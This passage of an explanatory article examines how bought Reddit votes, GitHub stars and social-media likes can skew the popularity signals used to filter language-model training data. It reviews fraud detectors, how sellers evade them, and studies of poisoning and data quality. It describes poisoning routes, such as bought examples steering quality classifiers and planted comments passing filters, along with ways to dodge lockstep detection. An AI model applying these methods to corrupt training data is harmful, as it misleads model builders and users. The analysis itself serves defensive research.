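With a fixed cut-off, 180 bought reviews would be enough for the filter to admit all ten million blender reviews in a pool of ten billion pages, including those of competitors who paid nothing. If the filter keeps a billion pages, blender reviews would make up 1% of the corpus and push out ten million other pages. With GPT-3's random cut-off, the same purchase would get only 2.6% of the reviews admitted.

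The general condition for passing a fixed cut-off *t* is

share of the reference set ≥ share of the web × *t* / (1 − *t*)

so rare kinds of page are cheap to promote and common ones are expensive. The hundred bought answers imagined earlier would make no difference to most pages, but they could be decisive for a subject that hardly anyone writes about. Generic advertising, which fills much of the web, would need a far larger purchase.

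Real classifiers are less precise than the ideal one. *DataComp-LM*'s classifier uses words and pairs of words, most of which a blender review shares with other pages. Extra reviews would therefore raise the scores of blender reviews by less than the table suggests, and would slightly raise those of other pages about kitchens. A vote bought for WebText could also bring in the manufacturer's own sales page, whereas one bought on Explain Like I'm Five brings in an answer, perhaps on how blenders work. The classifier would then give higher scores to explanations of blenders, which are less useful to someone selling them.

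### Evidence that people fake votes

Reddit forbids vote manipulation. Its *AB 587 Terms of Service Report*, filed with the state of California, cites a rule against "content manipulation". People do it anyway, because a few fake votes in the first minutes can put a post in front of people who add real ones. According to *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), *r/popular*, one of the site's default feeds, ranks posts by a "hot" score that probably depends on their age, their votes and how quickly they attract comments.

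Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor measured this kind of effect in a randomised experiment published in 2013. On a social news site similar to Reddit, they gave some new comments a single upvote at random. On average, those comments ended up with ratings 25% higher than comments the researchers had left alone.

In a later experiment on Reddit itself, the computer scientists Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger also found that one random upvote raised a post's score, by 11% on average. They found no such gain for comments. Collins described the experiment for general readers in *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*. If the results hold generally, a buyer gets some free votes when promoting a link, as for WebText, but has to pay for every vote on an answer of the kind *DataComp-LM* uses.

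Larger efforts have also worked. Vice's *Researchers Apologize for Gaming Reddit with Fake Accounts* describes how researchers used accounts created through web proxies to easily send posts to the front page of *r/netsec*, a computer security forum. They had less success on the much busier *r/worldnews*, but could still bury posts there with downvotes, in one case cutting a score from 70 to 30. Carman, Koerber and colleagues (2019) studied the same problem in *Manipulating visibility of political and apolitical threads on Reddit via score boosting*.

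Public relations firms have bought Reddit votes for clients. One of them, Hack PR, described buying upvotes on Fiverr, a marketplace for small freelance jobs, to push a newspaper article to the top of *r/politics* (The Next Web, 2017). The firm said more than 50 media outlets covered the story within days. It wanted press coverage and had no apparent interest in training text, but an article promoted this way would have far exceeded WebText's threshold.

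Reddit has since published figures on what it catches. According to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, its automated systems revoke close to two million inauthentic votes a day, block 23 million views of spam and catch about 25,000 posts and comments. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* reports that it also removes around 100,000 accounts a day. Global Dating Insights describes the two million as votes on posts, averaged over three months in 2026. That figure would exclude votes on comments, including the answers used in *DataComp-LM*.

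Two million votes a day could raise a million posts from a score of 1 to 3. At that rate, it would take just over a week to supply as many pages as WebText contained. This comparison only gives a sense of scale, since most buyers probably concentrate their votes on far fewer posts. The two million also includes only votes that Reddit caught. Without an estimate of the ones it missed, nobody can work out what share of the remaining votes are fake.

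Revoking votes protects a corpus only if its builder reads the scores afterwards. Revoking them now does nothing for WebText, whose links date from 2017 or earlier. Reddit's systems look for coordinated patterns, which large purchases are likely to produce. But two votes were enough to qualify a link for WebText, and two votes from two old accounts hardly form a pattern.

### Wikipedia citations as an alternative

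For its 2023 LLaMA model, Meta relied on Wikipedia's editors instead of Reddit's voters. It trained a classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites as references from random web pages, and discarded pages that looked more like the random ones. *RedPajama* (2024), an open reproduction of LLaMA's training data, did the same with 300,000 training samples. Its team had to guess Meta's cut-off score, and chose the one that left the amount of text Meta had reported. A cut-off chosen to produce a desired amount of text could be too loose or too strict for quality.

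A Wikipedia citation is in one respect easier to fake than karma, because anyone can add a link without needing any votes, though any other editor can delete it. Since 2007 the English Wikipedia has also tagged its outgoing links for search engines to ignore, which removed one of the main reasons for planting them. A corpus builder who treats cited pages as examples of good writing ignores the tag and gives people a new reason to plant links.

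In 2011, Andrew West and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania compiled the first collection of link spam on Wikipedia. They found that spammers did badly because editors usually removed the links before many people had seen them. They calculated that a spammer could do better by adding links to very popular articles and collecting visitors before editors reacted. In a companion study, they examined more than 235,000 added links and trained a classifier that caught 64% of the spam while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the legitimate links.

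The strategy that worried the researchers, placing short-lived links on popular articles, is of little use for getting into a reference set. A link that lasts 20 minutes brings visitors, but it will probably be gone when a corpus builder copies the encyclopedia. It would work better to add a plausible citation to an article that hardly anyone reads and wait. These studies are 15 years old and don't show how many such links survive.

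Manipulation is easier to guard against on Wikipedia than on Reddit. Wikipedia's edit history is public, so a corpus builder can see who added each citation and when, and could accept only those that have survived for a year. Reddit publishes a post's score but not who voted for it, so outsiders can't check whether the votes came from established members or new accounts.

Old links are a weakness of both systems, and old spam labels have the same problem. If a link seller has taken over an address since an editor cited it or a Reddit user recommended it, the classifier will learn from the seller's posts. Training on a copy of the page from around the date of the citation or vote would avoid this.

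### Do many votes average out?

These classifiers learn from hundreds of thousands of votes, so random errors, such as a dull answer that got lucky, should cancel out. But buyers pay to promote particular products and opinions, so their errors all point the same way, and in the blender example 180 of them were enough.

Even random errors may do more damage than the reply implies. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) flipped some of the labels used to train filters and found that filtering was highly sensitive to these errors. Token-level classifiers still worked well with poor labels, but document-level classifiers, the kind *DataComp-LM* uses, did not. The experiment aimed to remove chosen kinds of knowledge from training text, so its results may not fully apply to quality filtering.

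Averaging also can't remove a feature that all the examples share. Every good example in *DataComp-LM* is a question or instruction with an answer, and several studies suggest that the classifier learned this format along with, or instead of, quality:

- *Gaperon* hid 35 questions from standard benchmarks among 99,965 web documents and ranked them all with four classifiers. Its authors concluded that *DataComp-LM*'s classifier was the one that would raise the share of leaked test questions in a corpus.
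- Nait Saada and colleagues trained classifiers on several reference sets, including *DataComp-LM*'s combination of instructions and forum answers. They concluded that what such classifiers treat as quality is closely related to similarity of style or subject.
- *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* found that the classifier kept too little text about code, and that models trained on its selection were worse at code than models trained on a more varied one.

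The benchmark result can be read another way, since clear questions with correct answers may well be good training text. *DataComp-LM* might also have scored well because its filter let test questions into the training data. The paper checked for this by removing passages that overlapped with two of the benchmarks and training again. Scores rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7 on MMLU and from 77.9 to 78.4 on a test of everyday reasoning, so leaked questions don't explain the good results on those two.

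Classifiers trained on a language model's grades instead of votes are still influenced by format. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information, then scored both versions with three such classifiers, including Hugging Face's educational filter. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and 7% of the pages failed in their original form but passed once rewritten. People who graded 100 of the documents by the language model's instructions gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than the model did, on a scale of 0 to 5, so the classifiers' high scores come partly from the grades they were trained on.

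A spammer with access to a language model may not need to buy votes. Adding text to someone else's page can also work. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that 47.1% of pages with planted comments survived quality filtering in its test of the pipeline behind Olmo 3.

If classifiers mostly learn format, bought votes are also less of a concern. Top-voted and unpopular answers on Explain Like I'm Five are both short explanations in plain English, so a classifier trained on the unpopular ones might choose much the same pages. This would be easy to test by training a classifier on each set and comparing language models trained on the pages each one chooses, but nobody seems to have published the comparison. If the models did equally well, corpus builders could stop using votes without making their models worse, and bought votes would no longer affect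 which pages the classifier chooses.

No study has tested the harm directly either, by putting bought documents into a reference set, filtering a corpus with the resulting classifier and measuring the effect on a model. *MiniCPM4* comes closest to a safeguard, since its developers test candidate examples for their value in training before they train a classifier on them. This should expose a set of examples that is poor overall, but it would probably miss 180 blender reviews in a set of 200,000 good documents.

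### Votes as labels in 2026

Researchers still use votes as labels, and not only to filter pretraining text. *KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) used about 400,000 Reddit comments to train a reward model, a program that scores a chatbot's replies during later training. A comment was labelled as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment or post it answered. This ratio adjusts for the size of the forum, but it gives a manipulator two ways to change a label. If a comment has a score of three and the comment it answers has a score of ten, either one upvote on the reply or three downvotes on the comment it answers would change the reply's label to rewarding.

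Scott and Roberts removed explicit, non-English and non-text material, but they list no check for fake votes. Their reward model correctly predicted the labels of unseen comments 71% of the time. Chatbots trained with it became slightly better at recognising humour, but less truthful in every version of the experiment. Truthfulness fell even when the chatbots were trained on ordinary conversations and no Reddit text, so Scott and Roberts suspect that the reward itself conflicts with accuracy.

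Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, found a related pattern in 1.17 million answers from Reddit and the question-and-answer sites Quora and Zhihu. Answers with more votes tended to have more emotional appeal and more memorable phrasing, while answers with explicit reasoning tended to have slightly fewer votes. This suggests that votes may be a poor way to select text that teaches a model to reason, though the study measured only associations and did not train a model on the answers.

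Unlike Scott and Roberts, Zhang and colleagues screened for anomalies. They compared answers only with others to the same question, sorted them into four levels by votes, and dropped questions where the engagement was extremely concentrated or otherwise odd. This screen should catch a question where someone bought 500 votes for one answer, along with some where an honest answer went viral, but it is much less likely to catch a small purchase. If four answers have 3, 4, 5 and 6 votes, buying four votes for the answer with 3 moves it to first place and pushes each of the others down a level, and the totals still look ordinary. Reddit could check which accounts cast those four votes, but researchers who have only the totals can't.

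## Bought stars on GitHub

Reddit's vote totals don't show who voted, but GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, long published who had starred each project and when. Outsiders could therefore search the whole site for fake stars. Separately, a team building a code model tested the effect of limiting a corpus to projects with many stars.

### What a star records

GitHub keeps code in repositories, each holding one project's files and their history. Any user can give a repository one star without running its code, and GitHub describes the count as showing "an approximate level of interest". According to *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen and Sood, 2026), people use stars to bookmark a project, signal approval to their followers or support its maintainer.

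A repository can get many stars without being software. ClickHouse's *Everything You Always Wanted To Know About GitHub* ranks repositories by stars, and the top nine are mostly lists of links and study guides. The first piece of software is React, a tool for building web pages, in tenth place.

Stars still appeal to corpus builders. GitHub had more than 28 million public repositories in January 2023, many of them homework or abandoned experiments, and a builder can look up a star count without reading any code.

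### How StarScout finds fake stars

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes a dozen star sellers found through an ordinary Google search. Most had a minimum order of 50 or 100 stars, charged from 10 cents to about $2 per star, and promised delivery within hours or days. Users also trade stars on exchange sites, and some companies have offered gifts for them, though GitHub forbids all three practices.

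The team's detector, StarScout, looks for two patterns. In the low-activity pattern, an account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and is never active again. In the lockstep pattern, the same accounts keep starring the same repositories at about the same time. StarScout flags a group of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories if each repository received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within a 30-day window. It finds these groups with CopyCatch, an algorithm Facebook has used against fake likes.

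A seller who uses new accounts for every customer produces the first pattern, and one who reuses the same accounts produces the second. But a seller with thousands of accounts could avoid both by picking a different random mix for each order.

Fake accounts also star famous projects to look normal, so a repository with some fake stars may have bought none. StarScout therefore counts a repository as having run a campaign only if it meets two conditions:

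- in at least one month it gained more than 50 fake stars, and they made up over half of that month's total;
- fake stars make up more than 10% of all the stars it has ever received.

The team ran StarScout on data from July 2019 to December 2024 in GHArchive, a public record of GitHub activity. The data included 326 million stars, and StarScout flagged about six million of them, in 26,254 repositories. Of these, 18,617 met the conditions for a campaign. Their campaigns involved 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million fake stars, or 1.2% of all the stars in the data.

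### How far to trust the count

To see how much StarScout misses, He and colleagues used a list of 847 repositories from a known malware network that had used suspicious stars. StarScout found 688 of them (81%) and 76% of the 15,672 accounts involved.

Nobody outside GitHub can confirm that a star was bought, so it is harder to measure how many repositories were wrongly flagged. The team instead checked how many had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025. About 90% of the campaign repositories were gone, compared with 5% of random repositories with at least 50 stars. Among accounts, 57% of those in the campaigns were gone, compared with 3.5% of random ones.

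This is good evidence that StarScout finds abuse, but mostly the kind that GitHub removes. It is much weaker evidence about the 1,783 campaign repositories still online, which a corpus builder is more likely to collect. The team warns that even a detector that was right 99% of the time would have wrongly flagged about 180 repositories.

The count also leaves out small purchases. A customer who ordered the common minimum of 50 stars and received exactly 50 would fall just short of the first condition.

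### The 2024 surge and what it promoted

Campaigns began to increase in 2022 and surged in 2024. At the peak in July 2024, 3,499 repositories with campaigns made up 16.7% of all repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month.

Most of the campaigns probably promoted malware. The team could not open the deleted repositories, so it inferred this from their names, which often advertised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. It also examined a random sample of 299 repositories that remained, excluding any that had reached GitHub's trending page or published software packages. Of these, 31% were spam or phishing, 20% were tutorials or demonstrations, and 15% were AI projects, a category that included research code and start-ups' products.

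For a code corpus, the number of campaigns may overstate the problem. About 84% of the repositories were active for less than ten days, so a builder who copies GitHub once may miss many of them. The ones they do copy may contain little more than a description and a download link. But some last longer. One repository with 197 fake stars looked like a machine learning project for six months before its owner added a link to malware.

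### Whether bought stars attract real ones

The team also followed the campaign repositories month by month to see whether fake stars led to real ones. Their statistical model controlled for lasting differences between repositories and for changes that affected all of them. The table shows the change in a month's new real stars associated with a 1% increase in earlier stars.

| When the earlier stars arrived | If they were real | If they were fake |
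|---|---|---|
| One month before | +0.364% | +0.074% |
| Two months before | +0.148% | +0.029% |
| Three or more months before | +0.097% | −0.045% |

Fake stars were followed by slightly more real stars for up to two months, and by fewer after that. Doubling the number of fake stars in a month was associated with about 5% more real stars the next month, or half a star for a repository that normally gains ten a month.

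The bought stars may not have caused the later loss. The team acknowledges that an inexperienced, short-sighted maintainer might both buy stars and attract fewer real ones.

An experiment can rule out that kind of explanation. In May 2023, Shen and Sood bought 50 stars for each of 25 randomly chosen repositories with new Python packages, and asked acquaintances to star those 25 and 75 others. The 25 gained a median of 69 more stars than the packages left alone. Over the next five months, Shen and Sood found no detectable effect on downloads and no sign of extra real stars. With only 25 repositories, they could not have detected an effect as small as the one in the table, so the two studies don't conflict.

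### What has happened since

Attackers were still using fake stars to promote malware in late 2026. *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog found 1,559 malicious GitHub repositories posing mainly as game cheats. The attackers had set up 1,557 accounts that gave one another about 340,000 stars, an average of 218 per repository. They put the latest batch online in 11 hours. In June, *Fake GitHub Stars and AI Videos Mask a Crypto Clipper* (Mascellino, 2026) described another campaign that used fake stars to spread a program that steals cryptocurrency.

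*Weaponizing the Commons* (2026) uses StarScout to detect fake stars as part of a broader system for finding abuse on GitHub. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026), a study of software for building teams of AI agents, uses a simpler test. It flags a star if at least two of three things are true: the account is no more than a week old, its profile is empty, and the star arrived in an hour when the project received a burst of stars. For one popular project, most of the flagged stars came from accounts created the same day. Those stars could be fraudulent, but a project in the news also attracts people who join GitHub just to star it.

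Nobody has published a count of bought stars for 2025 or 2026 to compare with the 2024 surge, and outsiders would now struggle to produce one. ClickHouse warns that GHArchive has heavily undercounted stars since mid-2025. GitHub's *Upcoming access restrictions to public API endpoints and UI views* (2026) announced that only a repository's administrators and collaborators could see who had starred it, because spammers were using the lists to collect people's details. GitHub's *New API endpoint provides privacy-safe star history data* (2026) describes a replacement that gives dated totals without names. Outsiders can still spot a sudden jump in stars, but they can't check whether the same accounts starred ten other projects that month.

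### Training with and without a star filter

*The Pile* and other early corpora used stars to select code. In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) at BigCode, an open collaboration on language models for code, tested whether this helped. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 268 GB of deduplicated Python, Java and JavaScript files that had passed basic filters. They trained an identical model on only those of these files that came from repositories with at least five stars. Both models trained on 118 billion tokens.

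The star filter left 83 GB, or 31% of the text. The team tested both models in all three languages on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The scores below for these sets are the estimated share of problems that a model solves at least once in 100 attempts. The "Missing line" scores show how often a model exactly restored a line missing from a program.

| Test | Model | Java | JavaScript | Python |
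|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | All files | 35% | 33% | 36% |
| HumanEval | Five or more stars | 30% | 30% | 31% |
| MBPP | All files | 54% | 64% | 67% |
| MBPP | Five or more stars | 49% | 59% | 63% |
| Missing line | All files | 64% | 61% | 42% |
| Missing line | Five or more stars | 54% | 57% | 37% |

The model trained on starred code did worse on all of these tests, and also when the models had only one or ten attempts at each problem. It was slightly better at describing Python functions, scoring 18.04 against 17.67 on a measure of overlap with human descriptions. Ben Allal and colleagues attribute differences on this test to the share of Python in the training text, which the star filter had raised from 28% to 32%.

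One explanation for the drop is that the filtered model had less text to learn from. If a token averages about three characters, the filtered model went through its files roughly four times, while the other model went through its files little more than once. But the team saw the scores separate early in training and concluded that the quality of the data also contributed.

Repetition is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the filtered model fell behind before it could have seen its files many times. But this early gap doesn't show that starred code is worse, file for file. Popular repositories may be less varied, which can hurt a model even on its first pass. Training a third model on a random 83 GB of the same files would have helped separate the effect of stars from the effect of having less text, but the team didn't report doing this.

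### Why this is not evidence of harm from fraud

The *SantaCoder* filter counted bought stars as well as earned ones, but the team finished the experiment in December 2022, before the surge in fake stars. The filter only removed files, so any code it kept from repositories with bought stars was already in the unfiltered corpus. Filtering could have raised the share of such code at most about threefold, which matters little if the share was tiny to begin with.

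The problem is more likely the code that the filter removed. *SantaCoder* is therefore evidence that stars are a weak guide to training value, consistent with the poor results for links, rather than evidence that fraud damaged a model.

Nobody has published a paired test of repositories with bought stars like the one described earlier. StarScout's results could supply the repositories, but only those still online when the team copied them.

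### The price of five stars

Suppose the owner of a new repository wants it to pass a five-star filter. Owners can star their own repositories, so *Mutating the "Immutable"* (2026), a study of changes to released software, treats zero stars and one star as equivalent. After adding their own star, the owner needs four more. At 12 cents each, these would cost 48 cents, but the smallest order on the 2024 price list was 20 stars, for $2.40. The owner could instead get the four stars for free from friends or spare accounts.

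StarScout would not detect such a small purchase, because it excludes repositories with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars. The filter is therefore most vulnerable to purchases too small for the best public detector to flag.

Raising the threshold costs the buyer little and honest projects a lot:

| Stars required | Cheapest order | Price | What passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 20 stars | $2.40 | 31% of the text in *SantaCoder* |
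| At least 10 | 20 stars | $2.40 | About 26% of that text |
| More than 50 | 50 stars | $6.00 | About 1.5% of public repositories |

The last share comes from *Multi-Lingual Development & Programming Languages Interoperability* (2024), which found about 414,000 projects with more than 50 stars, compared with 28 million public repositories in January 2023. It counts repositories, not text, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other two shares.

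GitHub removes some bought stars, which raises the effective price somewhat. Saxena reports secondhand that in a 2023 test by the software company Dagster, only 75% of the stars from a cheap seller survived. At that rate, a buyer would need 67 stars to keep 50, which would cost about $8.

A high star threshold discards a lot of working code. A driver for an old laboratory scale may be correct, well documented and useful to the few people who own one, but never reach ten stars. In *SantaCoder*, more than 40% of the files came from repositories with no stars.

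### What later code corpora did

BigCode dropped the star filter from its final SantaCoder model and seems to have left it out of its next one. In *StarCoder* (2023), all the filters together removed fewer than 1% of the Python files that remained after deduplication, whereas even a one-star minimum would probably have removed far more.

Soldaini and colleagues still used a star rule, which they took from the StarCoder project along with rules on comments and web page code. Adding these rules to an earlier set improved their results, but they didn't test the star rule alone, so the gain may have come entirely from the other new rules.

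*Granite Code Models* (2024) describes four main rules for filtering code files, all based on content, such as removing files in which fewer than 25% of the characters are letters. It still uses a popularity signal for GitHub issues, the discussions in which users report bugs. It treats the number of participants as a sign of quality, though someone with a few spare accounts could raise that number too.

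*Seed-Coder* (2025) had a language model grade code files from 0 to 10, trained a smaller model to predict the grades, and removed only about the lowest-scoring 10% of its GitHub files. Bought stars would not affect such a filter, though faulty code that looks well written might still pass.

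## Likes and reposts on social networks

CopyCatch, the algorithm that StarScout uses to find fake stars, came out of Facebook's efforts to stop people selling likes. Studies of the market for likes show what bought attention costs and how sellers avoid detection. In a separate 2025 experiment, language models trained on popular posts from Twitter (now X) became worse at reasoning.

### Buying likes for an empty page

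For *Paying for Likes?* (2014), De Cristofaro, Friedman and colleagues set up 13 Facebook pages with no posts or pictures. The description on each began "This is not a real page, so please do not like it." They advertised five through Facebook and ordered 1,000 likes for each of the other eight from four sellers. Nobody has a reason to like an empty page, so the team could treat the vast majority of the likes as fake.

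Two of the eight orders never arrived, although the team had paid in advance. The other six brought 4,453 likes:

| Seller and target | Price | Likes delivered | Cost per like |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialFormula, worldwide | $14.99 | 984 | 1.5 cents |
| AuthenticLikes, US | $59.95 | 1,038 | 5.8 cents |
| AuthenticLikes, worldwide | $49.95 | 755 | 6.6 cents |
| SocialFormula, US | $69.99 | 738 | 9.5 cents |
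| MammothSocials, US | $95.00 | 317 | 30 cents |
| BoostLikes, US | $190.00 | 621 | 31 cents |

Most sellers delivered likes in bursts. In one AuthenticLikes order, more than 700 accounts liked the page within four hours. BoostLikes, the most expensive seller, spread its likes evenly over about two weeks. Its accounts also looked more normal. They had liked a median of 63 pages, compared with 34 for ordinary users and 1,200 to 1,800 for the other sellers' accounts. A month later, Facebook had closed 73 of the other sellers' accounts but only one from BoostLikes.

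The advertised pages also attracted suspicious likes. When the team advertised a page worldwide, 96% of its likes came from India. The accounts that responded to Facebook's advertisements had typically liked 600 to 1,000 pages. Sellers' accounts may click on advertisements to make their activity look more varied. A page can therefore collect fake likes even if its owner has never dealt with a seller.

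### How CopyCatch works

An account can like a page only once, so a seller needs 1,000 accounts to deliver 1,000 likes. Accounts are hard to get, so sellers use the same ones for many customers. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) defined the lockstep pattern described earlier as at least *n* accounts liking the same *m* pages, with the likes for each page falling within a short period. The periods for different pages can be months apart, so a seller can't avoid detection by waiting between orders.

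The program starts from a randomly chosen like and finds other accounts that liked the same page at about the same time. It then looks for other pages that these accounts liked together. It keeps adjusting the set of pages and the time periods to include more accounts, until the group stops changing. It also counts accounts that match most but not all of the pages.

Facebook keeps its real limits secret. The paper's example uses 20 accounts, five pages and one week. Suppose that a seller has *A* accounts and *P* customers, and uses as many accounts as possible on each order. All the accounts can like the first four pages, but only 19 can like each page after that. The most likes the seller can deliver at once is

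4*A* + 19(*P* − 4)

With 1,000 accounts and 100 customers, that is 5,824 likes instead of 100,000. Any further likes have to be limited to fewer than 20 a week per page, or about three a day.

A more careful seller can do better by picking 300 of the 1,000 accounts at random for each page, which gives the 100 customers 30,000 likes in total. By a rough calculation, the chance that any 20 of the accounts share five pages is well under 1%. If matching four of the five pages is enough to raise suspicion, the seller can use only about 160 accounts a page, which still gives 16,000 likes. Finding the best pattern is a version of the Zarankiewicz problem, a graph theory question from 1951 that had no general solution when the paper came out.

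In February 2013, the CopyCatch team investigated 22 of the groups that the program had flagged on Facebook and found that all 22 had obtained likes deceitfully. The likes came from malicious browser extensions in 13 cases and from fake accounts in only five. Many fake likes therefore came from the accounts of real people who probably didn't know about them. The check shows that CopyCatch rarely flagged legitimate groups, but it didn't measure how many deceitful ones the program missed.

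### How sellers adapted

BoostLikes shows how a seller can counter detectors like this by delivering likes slowly and mixing paid likes with ordinary ones. In *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms*, Ikram, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2017) tested whether a similar algorithm could separate sellers' accounts from ordinary ones by the pages they had liked, using the accounts collected in the earlier study of empty pages.

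For the other sellers' orders, between 86% and 98% of the accounts the algorithm flagged were sellers' accounts. For BoostLikes, 47% were, because the algorithm flagged 588 of the 606 ordinary users in the test along with all 523 BoostLikes accounts. BoostLikes accounts had liked popular pages such as "SpongeBob SquarePants", which many ordinary users like too.

This test was somewhat unfair to CopyCatch because the team lacked detailed data on when each account liked each page. Facebook has those times and could probably do better, though the times are less useful when likes arrive slowly.

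Ikram and colleagues then tried to detect sellers' accounts from the text of their posts. These accounts wrote posts with 43% fewer words, used a smaller vocabulary and shared other people's material more often. A classifier trained on such features found 93% of the sellers' accounts, and at least 99% of the accounts it flagged did belong to sellers. The study predates language models that can write convincing posts for almost nothing, so the method may work less well now.

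Other researchers built detectors to withstand this kind of disguise. Hooi, Shin and colleagues, in *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*, tested one on 1.47 billion Twitter follower links. It found a group of more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had posted tweets showing that they used services that sell followers.

### What fake engagement costs now

NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, regularly buys fake engagement to see how well social networks deal with it. In the latest round, described in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), the centre bought engagement for 126 posts on seven networks in autumn 2025. More than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 likes, comments, shares, views and follows. Views on X were the cheapest, at €10 for 156,000.

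The team also compared the price of a ready-made fake account on each network, and checked how much of what it had bought was still there about a month later:

| Network | Price of a fake account | Accounts removed after five weeks | Engagement left after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 euro cents | 22% | 84% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% or 83% (the report gives both) |
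| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 70% |

Fake likes can remain after a network removes the accounts that gave them. VKontakte, a Russian network, removed nearly all of these accounts but left most of their engagement in place. Bluesky removed half the accounts and none of the engagement. A corpus builder who waits a month before reading the counts would avoid more than half of the fake engagement on X but none of it on Bluesky.

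Sellers also took longer to deliver. About 96% of the fake engagement arrived within 72 hours in 2024, compared with 76.5% in 2025. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret the slower delivery as a sign of better defences. It could also mean that more sellers are spacing out their orders, as BoostLikes did.

Sellers who make their own accounts usually have to confirm each one with a code sent to a phone. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced a Cambridge University index that tracks the daily price of these confirmations on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. Euronews (2025) reports that prices start at 8 cents. Over the year to July 2025, the average was $4.93 in Japan and 26 cents in the United States. At the American price, a seller could confirm 500 accounts for $130 and reuse them for other customers. If each account served 100 customers, the confirmation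 would add about a quarter of a cent to the cost of a like.

After an earlier round of the tests, NATO StratCom COE's *How social media companies are failing to combat inauthentic behaviour online* estimated that more than 90% of purchased engagement serves commercial purposes.

Some networks of accounts react to their own posts. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano et al., 2026) studied posts that X had classified as Japanese between May 2024 and March 2026, and found 734,173 accounts, posting mainly in Chinese, that kept repeating the same messages. In discussions with at least 1,000 reactions, most of the reactions to these accounts came from other accounts in the group. A filter that required 500 reactions could admit such posts even if hardly anyone outside the network had responded. X has since suspended 97% of the accounts.

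### Bought plays on Deezer

The French music service Deezer provides a rare estimate of how much of a popularity signal is fake. TechRepublic's *Deezer Moves to Demonetize AI-Generated Music Streams Amid Widespread Fraud* reports that the company detected 13.4 million AI-generated tracks in 2025. Deezer judged up to 85% of the streams of such tracks to be fraudulent and stopped paying for those streams. People fake streams to collect royalties. Streaming services pay royalties from a limited pool, so each fraudulent payment leaves less for other musicians, according to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

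For AI-generated tracks, the number of plays is a very poor measure of how many people wanted to hear them. But these tracks made up only about 0.5% of all streams on Deezer, and up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent, according to the company's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025). Fraudulent plays of AI tracks would then be at most 0.35% of all streams. A popularity signal can therefore be nearly worthless for one kind of item and still be fairly reliable overall.

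Deezer's figures depend on its own detection system, which it plans to sell, and "up to" means the typical share may be lower. The figures also concern music, so they don't measure how much of the engagement with written posts is fake.

### The "brain rot" experiment

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested how popular posts affect a language model. They started with a million public Twitter posts from 2021 to 2023 and measured each post's popularity as its total likes, retweets, replies and quotes. Their "junk" set consisted of posts with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 interactions, which put them in the most popular 3%. The control set consisted of posts with more than 100 tokens and no interactions. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens.

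The team further trained four existing chatbots, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on these posts. It trained them on the text three times, then on 5,000 instructions with answers to restore their ability to follow requests.

Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, suffered the most on reasoning. When it worked step by step through hard school science questions, it got 72.1% right after training on the control posts and 57.2% after training on the junk. Its score fell steadily as the share of junk rose:

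| Share of junk in the training text | Science questions | Finding information in long texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 |

The other three models lost between 3.9 and 6.7 points on the science questions. Many of Llama's new mistakes came from answering without working through the problem first. Llama also followed harmful instructions more often.

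The team had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sort posts by content into a second pair of junk and high-quality sets. Training Llama only on this junk lowered its science score from 76.6 to 67.7, but the loss disappeared when a fifth of the text was high quality. Junk chosen by engagement and length together was therefore more harmful than junk chosen by GPT-4o-mini.

### Separating popularity from length

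The main comparison doesn't show whether popularity or shortness did the damage, because the junk was both short and popular while the control was neither. Xing and colleagues therefore trained Llama on sets that they had chosen by length alone or by popularity alone. The table shows how many points lower the model scored after junk than after the matching control:

| How the team chose the posts | Science questions | Long texts |
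|---|---|---|
| Length only | 10.0 | 16.9 |
| Popularity only | 16.6 | 13.7 |
| Both | 14.9 | 18.7 |

Popularity mattered more than length for reasoning, but less for long texts. Short length doesn't explain why the popular posts were harmful, because posts with more than 500 interactions were about 10% longer on average than posts with none. The popular posts made up 2.84% of the collection and 2.86% of its text, while posts with no interactions made up 42.68% of the collection and 38.99% of its text.

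The training data didn't include the likes, so this doesn't mean that the likes themselves mattered. Popular posts may differ from others in who wrote them, what they are about or how they sound. The short popular posts contained more anger, more negative feeling and more uses of "I" and "me" than the control posts. Repetition is an unlikely explanation because the control posts contained more near-duplicates.

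### How much of the damage was specific to popular posts

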